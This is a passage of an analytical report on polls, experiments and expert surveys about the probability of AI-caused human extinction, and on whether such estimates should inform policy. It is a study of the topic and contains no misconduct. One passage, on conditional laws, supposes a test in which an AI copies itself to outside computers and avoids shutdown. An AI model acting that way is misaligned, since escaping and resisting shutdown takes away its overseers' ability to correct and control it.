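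The 17% of the public who gave the clearest answer, "almost certain", seem to hold a view that is rare among researchers. In the 2023 survey, which asked a different question, only about one AI researcher in twenty put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 70% or more.

News reports blurred the scale further. Common Dreams' headline, "Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity", used the combined figure, which groups people who see a moderate risk with those who are almost certain. Cumhuriyet wrote that 70% of Kamala Harris voters considered the risk "medium", but that figure also included those who considered it higher.

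The other three polls are even less informative about probability. A person can be very concerned about a 1% chance that everyone dies, and Quinnipiac's wording, that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, is a weak claim. CBS asked about harm, which might mean a few injuries. Reuters asked about the companies' efforts, and someone who thinks extinction impossible could still want them to try harder. Two of the polls produced the figure 73%, and a careless briefer could easily present them as confirming each other.

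#### Before and after

Pollsters could detect a change in opinion only by asking a question in the same words before and after the posts. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The margin of error was three points, so the rise could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Neither question was about extinction, so people may have become more worried about that without changing their general opinion of AI.

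In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, three months before the posts, 27% considered it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and fewer than one in ten of those who thought extinction likely did so. People who really expected AI to kill them would probably rank it higher, so many of these respondents may have formed the opinion while answering the question, or meant something much weaker than "more likely than not".

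### Concern since 2023

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023, 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% in late 2024 (MarketingProfs). YouGov reports that it rose between March and June 2025.

The AI researchers' median estimate doubled from 5% to 10% between autumn 2023 and December 2024, while public concern was falling. The public could not have known about the increase, because the second survey wasn't published until September 2026. Still, the two trends show that a poll of public concern can't replace a survey of experts.

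Concern has also split along political lines, which the national figure doesn't show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in 2026. Both groups had access to the same expert estimates, so something else, such as trust in technology companies or in the president who supports them, probably explains much of the difference.

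YouGov's April 2023 survey is the best evidence that people's concern about a risk can differ from how likely they think it is. YouGov asked 1,000 people how likely each of nine possible causes of extinction was and how concerned they were about it. More people thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to cause extinction (62%) than thought AI was (44%), yet slightly more were concerned about AI (46%) than about an act of God (42%). Perhaps people feel that worrying about AI might do some good.

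In the same poll, 43% of people were concerned about human extinction in general, but 66% were concerned about extinction through nuclear war. YouGov recognised this contradiction as the conjunction fallacy. Naming a cause seems to raise concern by itself, so people will tend to report more worry when a poll asks only about AI than when it asks about extinction in general.

YouGov also checked whether its earlier questions had made people more worried. Its first poll, of 20,810 adults, mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. The second poll left this out and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, but the result was again 46%. The answers are therefore fairly stable, though they measure concern rather than probability.

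### Experiments and message tests

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination, or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made readers more afraid of catastrophe, but these readers still worried more about present harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

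This is the largest and most carefully designed of the studies, and it is good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out other concerns. It can't rule out that months of coverage would, or that legislators with limited sitting days would drop one topic for another. It also compared different topics rather than different probabilities.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would make people act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18 (three on each of six themes), and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced.

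The method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Each theme had only three messages, too few to represent it well, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues also work for organisations that want to mobilise the public. They asked what would motivate action such as signing a petition, not what people believed, and someone who thinks extinction quite likely may still prefer to sign a petition about children.

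Ten months later, a post about extinction drew more than 150 million views, which suggests that such messages can hold people's attention under the right conditions. This doesn't refute the ranking, because reading a post is much easier than contacting a representative.

#### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard event of March 2026, whose audience started with a median estimate in the 40–60% band, also tested whether a talk could change those estimates. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same band.

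Reports of the event could easily overstate the change. The mean estimate rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, but the median moved up a whole band, to 60–80%, which looks like a rise of 20 points. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them.

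*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had no control group, so some people might have changed their answers after any evening spent thinking about extinction. The results leave out about half of the roughly 180 attendees. Some of those included may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, though their answers were anonymous. Kestin and Soares, who wrote the paper, were also the event's moderator and speaker. They acknowledge most of these problems.

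#### Arguments, and a number that lowered estimates

AI Impacts describes a less formal test, which it calls "small and scrappy", in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and gave their estimate again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. On average, the arguments raised estimates by only about 1.3 percentage points.

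AI Impacts included a control argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and participants rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Each argument had only roughly 45 participants, so much of this is probably noise. The answer format also affected estimates, as it had in the public survey alongside the 2022 tournament. People gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons, which included "under 1%", than when they used a slider or typed a number.

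The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising participants' estimates, and a reader pointed out a likely reason. Participants read that experts put substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction, but the participants' own median was 11% and their mean was 24%, so most of them would have had to lower their estimates to move towards the experts' view.

#### Executives' warnings and a real incident

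In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which focus groups of conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second script replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants hadn't heard, and Engagious found a "sizable persuasive effect".

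This fits the research on stories and statistics, but it is weak evidence. Engagious does not report the number of participants or the size of the effect, and it had no control group. It also made other changes to the script between rounds, any of which could have helped. For example, it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction.

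In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophic risks. This suggests that people may accept regulation without believing in catastrophe.

### Persuading people and informing them

In most of these tests, a message counts as successful if it makes people more worried or more willing to act. That measure suits a campaign, but it is a poor one for an adviser who wants a minister to know what experts think.

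Suppose half of an audience puts the risk at 1% and the other half at 30%, and a speaker accurately tells them that AI researchers' median estimate is 10%. If everyone adopts that figure, the audience's average estimate falls from 15.5% to 10%. A campaign trying to raise concern would drop this message, even though every listener now knows the researchers' median. The expert opinion argument in the AI Impacts test may have failed for this reason. The 17% of Americans who told Politico's pollsters that destruction was almost certain would also become less worried if they adopted the typical researcher's estimate.

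The Harvard audience left with higher estimates and more confidence in them. Kestin and Soares take the extra confidence as a sign of greater clarity. It might be, but an hour of discussion can also make people surer of a guess. To find out whether an audience has learned something, a researcher would have to ask what the experts estimated, for which outcome and by what date. AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument they had read, but people who misunderstand an argument often think they understand it.

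No published study seems to have varied only the stated probability of an AI catastrophe. Each of the tests above changed the subject, the argument, the speaker or the story. When psychologists varied the chance of an electric shock from 1% to 99%, the amount people would pay to avoid it hardly changed. People might be just as insensitive to the probability of extinction.

An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning people to read Hubinger's sentence with 1%, 10% or 50% in it, then asking them how worried they were, what they thought the number meant and which policies they supported. Another group should read the sentence without a number, because the post that spread furthest didn't have one.

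## Whether these estimates should inform policy

The fullest argument against basing policy on these estimates comes from the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nobody can justify any particular figure for the risk, though they don't claim to know that it is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) republished the essay because talk of p(doom) was driving public debate, and added that they weren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. They want policymakers to understand that these estimates, unlike almost every other forecast policymakers see, don't come from a validated method.

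The argument runs as follows:

1. A government that acts on a probability must be able to justify it to people who doubt it.
2. Past cases can't justify it, because nothing like extinction by AI has happened.
3. Theory can't justify it, because nobody has a reliable model of how AI would cause extinction.
4. A forecaster's record can't justify it, because nobody can demonstrate skill at forecasting rare, unique events.
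5. The figures are therefore guesses, and writing them as numbers gives them authority they haven't earned.

### The duty to justify a number

A law needs a justification that odds on a horse race don't, because people have to obey the law but can ignore the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and change. The companies and researchers who would lose from such a ban are entitled to ask why it is needed, and telling them that forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 5% doesn't answer the question. People would likewise ask for evidence if Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years.

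Many forecasters do give reasons. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament wrote theirs down, and Narayanan and Kapoor praise the organisers for publishing them but are less impressed by the reasons themselves. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this speculation no better informed than anyone else's.

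They are harsher about surveys that publish only totals, which they think policymakers should ignore. The survey of AI researchers also has a low response rate. It was 10% in the round published in September 2026, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. But of the 1,489 who answered a question about extinction or severe disempowerment, 51% put the chance at 10% or more. That is about 760 people who publish at the main AI venues, regardless of what the nearly 18,000 who didn't reply think. An official can cite this as evidence that the worry extends well beyond a few campaigners, though it doesn't show that the chance is 10%.

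### Past cases and theories

Most forecasts depend somewhat on the choice of reference class, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the problem is far worse for extinction by AI. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers count as similar, which is good enough for setting a premium. The comparisons offered for AI, such as the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people, don't show whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

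Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the difference from other forecasts is "a matter of degree, not kind", which supports their critics' case. If evidence weakens gradually between a coin toss and a pure guess, a poor forecast can still have some value. Past cases can also help with parts of the question, such as how often companies skip safety tests when a rival is ahead, or how quickly governments tighten rules after a small disaster.

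Good evidence about one part of an estimate helps less than it may seem if another part remains very uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good evidence puts the chance of everything else needed for a catastrophe at 20%, but the chance of losing control of a superintelligence could be anywhere from 1% to 90%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then between 0.2% and 18%, and better evidence about the first part would hardly narrow that range.

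A theory can sometimes provide a basis for a probability when there are no past cases. In one Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Asteroids are the closest real example among threats to humanity. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin the world's harvests. AI risk depends on inventions and governments, which don't follow such a regular pattern.

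Forecasters have nevertheless built models of when powerful AI will arrive. For a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated how fast the computing power available for training AI was growing, guessed how much a human-level system would need (partly by comparison with the brain), and calculated when enough would be available. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the premises held up very well, but the main prediction, which was for the 2050s, was about twenty years too late.

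A sceptic can say that even successful theories of AI do no better than this. A defender can answer that the assumptions were explicit, so other people could correct them. For example, in 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. The sceptic and the defender are both right, but even a perfect model of this kind would only give a date for the technology, not the chance that it kills everyone.

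### Showing skill at rare events

A forecaster who has neither past cases nor a theory to support an estimate can still appeal to a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except when it is below 1%, and then reports 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

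The second forecaster greatly exaggerates small risks, but this barely affects their score. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only one event in a hundred is affected, and the penalty each time is very small. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the honest forecaster to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead under the logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take around a trillion. They conclude that a tendency to overestimate tiny risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

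That is too strong, because the numbers depend on the set-up. Their two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic rule, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. A tournament of that size would be a lot of work, but organisers could run one on rare events that resolve within a year, and it would identify anyone who habitually says 1% when they should say 0.01%.

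Even a good record of forecasting dam failures or bank collapses wouldn't show that the skill carries over to human extinction. Calling several elections correctly wouldn't make a forecaster's prediction of an alien landing credible, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI catastrophe is about as far as an alien landing from anything forecasters have practised on.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. The logarithmic scoring rule gives forecasters another reason to raise their estimates, because it infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. An unsure forecaster does better to choose a figure towards the top of their range.

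The argument about scoring is weaker than the argument about who becomes a forecaster. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10% should report the average, 3.4%, even though two of the three possibilities are far lower. A decision-maker should act on that same average, so the scoring incentive causes no distortion here.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave them out because people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That rule may be fair in a debate about laws, but using it to judge whether 5% is too high or too low means ignoring reasons the estimate might be too low. For example, AI researchers' careers, and often a great deal of their money, depend on the belief that their work is safe.

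### The record so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned in 2022 to the AI progress that then took place:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
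| Its score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off. But they both expected too much of climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

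Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the second rule.

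The most important result for policy is that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with how worried they were about the long run. A legislator therefore can't use their accuracy to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the probability of extinction by AI and the experts' 3%.

The results on the AI questions alone favour the experts. Their forecast gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters' forecast did. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI results together would overstate the evidence, because fast general progress probably contributed to all of them. The results also support only the experts' view of how quickly AI improves, which is one part of the risk.

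#### Forecasts since 2024

Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by different groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18.

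Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but he still underestimated it. As a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% that September. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 were further off: their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those in September 2026.

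Forecasters did better in other assessments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that asked for predictions of end-of-2025 benchmark scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The only large error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. A forecaster writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence took the same survey and slightly overestimated benchmark scores but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. However, forecasting one year ahead is easier than answering a survey that runs to 2054.

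#### From three years to 2100

Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people who predicted very rapid improvement in AI have been right, but that there is less evidence so far for predictions that it would transform the world. He asks where the growth and the job losses are. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Since a catastrophe is an effect on the world, even a perfect record of predicting benchmark results would not show that forecasters can estimate its probability.

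The tournament's settled questions also covered only three years, while its extinction question covered 78. Extending a trend is often enough to forecast three years ahead, but the outcome over 78 years depends on things with no trend to extend, such as whether two governments sign a treaty or whether someone finds a way to make a superintelligence obey.

In the panel's 2026 answers, experts gave a much higher chance of catastrophe if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. Forecasters who hold a similar view and find that they underestimated the speed of progress should still raise their overall estimates. The size of the increase depends on their own conditional estimates, which can't be checked against the forecasting record.

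More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The answers will show whether people who forecast well over eight years share a view of the long-run risk.

### Borrowed authority, and deciding without a number

The last step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how people interpret the figures. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains that most probabilities people meet in daily life, such as the odds of surviving an operation, come from a known procedure. So when an expert gives a probability in their own field, listeners assume that it came from one too. A client whose financial adviser put the chance of ruin at 0.05% would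 be angry to learn that the adviser had guessed, even if the guess was sincere.

After Evan Hubinger's post in September 2026, several writers objected to putting numbers on AI extinction risk. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, wants AI company staff to keep warning people but leave out the percentages. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign", backed by a reputation instead of data. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the think tank RAND, who would call such forecasts "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events lead to extinction. He and his colleagues still accept that extinction can't be ruled out.

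Policymakers can also misunderstand what an expert meant by a number. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think experts are expressing vague fears as exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

All of this is a good case for saying how a figure came about. It is a weaker case for doing without one, because a decision can depend on a probability that nobody has stated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A rule that makes companies report AI incidents costs 1 unit, saves 2 by preventing ordinary accidents, and reduces the risk of catastrophe by 1%. A strict licensing law costs 20 units and reduces the risk by 30%. Their net benefits are:

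| Chance of catastrophe if nobody acts | Incident reporting | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +1.0 | −20 |
| 1% | +1.1 | −17 |
| 10% | +2.0 | +10 |

Licensing is worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 6.7%. A minister who rejects it because the estimates are unreliable adopts the same policy as one who is confident that the chance is 2%. The first minister is also acting as if the chance is below 6.7%, but hasn't said so, which makes that judgement harder to challenge.

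Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves. They conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it.

This is the most damaging objection to the essay's conclusion, but it does not refute the criticism of the estimates. It also does not support the opposite policy, since someone who says that development must stop because the risk is unknown is relying on an unstated probability too.

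Another reader raised a problem for anyone using the table's first column. Scientists can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline. Customers want products that do as they're told, so the companies that build AI also try to make it controllable. "If nobody acts" could therefore mean no new laws or no safety work of any kind, and the probability could be very different in the two cases.

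### Positions in between

Many people reject both a budget calculation based on a median and a ban on mentioning one.

#### Using only the ranking

A government could use the estimates only to rank risks, ignoring their sizes. Rowe and Beard defended this by arguing that exaggeration does no harm if it inflates every risk equally. But Narayanan and Kapoor suspect exaggeration for reasons specific to AI. If people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI forecasters, their estimates may exaggerate the risk from AI but not the risk from asteroids, and so rank AI too high. The ranking is more reliable when the same people judge every risk, and more reliable still when groups with very different estimates agree on the order.

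A government also can't use a ranking alone to decide how much to spend, because the top risk on a list might deserve most of the budget or very little of it.

#### Private decisions but not public ones

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using the forecasts. An investor who bets on a guess risks their own money and doesn't have to explain the bet to anyone.

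The distinction between private decisions and public policy is much less convincing for an AI company. If its staff put the chance of human extinction at 10% and it releases a more powerful model, the people who might die include billions who had no part in the decision. It would be strange to bar their governments from using the estimate to decide whether to protect them if the company can use it to decide whether to expose them to the risk. It might be better to classify decisions by who bears the risk, in which case few of an AI company's largest decisions would be private.

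#### Forecasting something else

Narayanan and Kapoor still support forecasting AI milestones and their economic effects, because these forecasts resolve soon enough for forecasters to build a track record. But they warn that a precise question can fail to measure what matters. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

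*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) includes a story about a similar mistake. A large manufacturer of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but its planners hadn't seriously considered what form that power would take, and customers would soon want laptops and games consoles. The forecast could have been exactly right without helping the company. Likewise, a minister with a perfect estimate of AI risk might not know whether to prepare for a rogue system, an engineered virus or a war.

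#### Policies that suit a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with many different estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Incident reporting is one such policy in the invented example, because its benefits cover its cost at every probability in the table. Two legislators who put the risk at 0.01% and 10% could both vote for it without discussing extinction, which makes it easier to pass in a divided parliament.

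The test, however, favors measures that help when the risk is low, and licensing fails it. If the chance of catastrophe is really 10%, a government that adopts only measures that pass will give up the largest benefit in the table. The reader who complained about uncertainty suggested a second condition, that the policies should also do good if the risk is *high*, but few measures do well under both conditions.

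Legislators who disagree about the current probability of catastrophe might still support a law that prepares strict rules now but brings them into force only after specified events, such as a test in which an AI copies itself to outside computers and avoids shutdown. They would have to agree on the trigger. The preparation is fairly cheap and does little harm if the danger never appears. However, the law would only help if a warning came early enough for the rules to work.

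### The charge of marketing

Some critics think that figures from AI company staff deserve no weight because they are advertising. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, argues more carefully in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings can help sell the product even if the danger is real and the warnings are sincere, because buyers will assume that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can also handle their emails. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, also looks at effects instead of motives. He argues that people who wanted to slow AI down gave the companies free publicity by proclaiming that it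 was about to change the world, and helped convince the White House that the nation's survival depended on AI.

The best-known reply is Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that most of the researchers in the December 2024 survey were academics with no company affiliation, and over half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. People who left AI companies have kept giving warnings, some at great expense. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger from superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology.

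Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* adds that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing, because they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies need to grow quickly and sell shares. It also says that speaking out can help a whistleblower's career and that the risk is impossible to quantify. Readers can believe that Hubinger is sincere without accepting his 10% estimate.

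Alexander's evidence is strong against a deliberate plot, but it doesn't answer Serazio or Marcus, who don't allege one. The 2013 conversation shows that Amodei didn't invent a danger to sell a product. But he was already worried years before he had seen anything inside an AI company, which is a problem for anyone who assumes that an insider's estimate reflects inside information. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly suspect that forecasters' numbers mostly reflect the beliefs they started with.

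An official who suspects that an estimate is salesmanship can ask whether the forecaster would have given the same figure whatever they had seen at work. If so, the figure carries no new information about the risk, whether it came from salesmanship or a long-held conviction. A description of what the forecaster saw would be more useful than the percentage. The suspicion applies mainly to company staff and much less to superforecasters, who have no AI product to sell.

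### Disagreements about facts and about legitimacy

Some of these disputes are factual, so evidence could change people's minds. One is whether forecasters who are skilled at short-run questions are also skilled at long-run ones, and the questions that resolve in 2030 will test this. Another is whether estimates of AI risk are inflated by the sort of people who volunteer them. Organisers could investigate this by paying a random sample of researchers enough that most of them reply. Whether restrictions would reduce the risk is probably the hardest question to answer, because nobody can observe the same world with and without a law.

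Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise is that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On that view, even a forecaster's excellent record on rare events might not justify such limits, because a government has to give its citizens reasons, and the record does little to explain why they must give something up.

Someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about forecasting and still reject this conclusion by applying their principle to the belief that advanced AI is safe enough to build. That belief is also controversial, and reasonable people who reject it will still be exposed to the danger if companies go ahead.

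Whether these estimates should inform policy depends on who has to prove their case, and existing law differs on this. A company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, while a government must usually show that a text or a piece of software is harmful before stopping its publication. An AI model resembles both, because it is software that people publish but it could also injure people who never chose to use it. Two legislators who agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5% can vote differently because one thinks of the model as a medicine and the other as a publication.

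Elected legislators can also pass a precautionary law without endorsing any probability. They can defend it with reasons that voters can examine, such as the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in or a company's admission that it has no plan for controlling a superintelligence. An estimate could still appear in the debate as a summary of what experts fear. The law's supporters would have to persuade people that the reasons justified the cost, but they wouldn't have to prove that the estimate was correct.

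## Ways of presenting an estimate to a decision-maker

An adviser who gives a minister an estimate also has to choose what to include with it. The table shows five ways to present the AI researchers' 2023 median estimate of the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

| Design | Example | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 5% | The middle answer | How far the answers differ, and what they rest on |
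| Figure and range | 5% (middle 90% of answers: 0–70%) | How far researchers disagree | Why they disagree |
| Figure and evidence statement | 5%, from personal judgement, with no past cases or tested model | How much weight the figure can bear | How far researchers disagree |
| Familiar comparison | Slightly less likely than four heads in a row | Roughly how large 5% is | That coin odds are known and these aren't |
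| Belief and plausibility | Belief 0.1%, plausibility 98% (invented) | How much the forecaster doesn't know | Which of the two figures to act on |

### A range beside the figure

Scientists and officials often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

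In the first experiment, people read an estimate of UK unemployment, global warming or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only the estimate. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. All participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
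| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust in the number with a range could be due to chance. Across all four online experiments, ranges did lower trust slightly, but the sentence lowered it more than three times as much. In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers saw a news story about unemployment. Those who read "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than those who read "3.9%" did, but trusted it about as much.

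Giving a range alongside a single figure works better than giving the range alone. In the third experiment, people trusted a reported fall in unemployment of "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" about as much as a reported fall of 116,000, but they had less trust in a fall of "between 17,000 and 215,000".

These numbers all described the present or the past. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 2,309 people in Britain either the latest number of daily COVID-19 deaths or a forecast for the coming week. Adding a range to the forecast (591 deaths a day, between 371 and 1,081) didn't clearly reduce trust in the number or its source. A larger study in 12 countries used a current statistic and found a very small drop in trust in the number. However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which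 a range of predicted deaths reduced people's trust in scientists. Advisers shouldn't expect admitting uncertainty to increase trust, since it never did in Kerr and colleagues' own studies.

The upper end of the researchers' answers about AI was 14 times their median, while the upper end of the COVID-19 forecast was less than twice its central figure. People may not notice how much wider the AI range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, readers found the number about equally uncertain. An adviser should therefore say in words that the researchers disagree enormously.

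The range "0–70%" shows where most experts' answers fell, unlike a statistician's range, which shows how far a measurement might be off. The true risk could lie outside 0–70%, and nobody can calculate how likely that is.

Keeping people's trust is also a questionable goal when an estimate is very uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues accept that people can reasonably trust a number less after learning that it is uncertain. If a minister trusts a p(doom) estimate just as much after seeing its range, the range may not have conveyed how uncertain the estimate is.

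### A statement about the evidence

A range can be narrow because the evidence is good, or because everyone made the same guess. The 241 language models in Kauk's study produced similar estimates, and an official who saw only their range would think the estimate unusually well supported. A separate statement of how good the evidence is prevents this mistake.

*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* reports two randomised trials of information about preventing COVID-19. Participants told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less than those told it was high quality. Those told nothing about its quality reacted much as if it were high. If officials react the same way, leaving out a statement about the quality of the evidence makes an AI estimate look better founded than it is.

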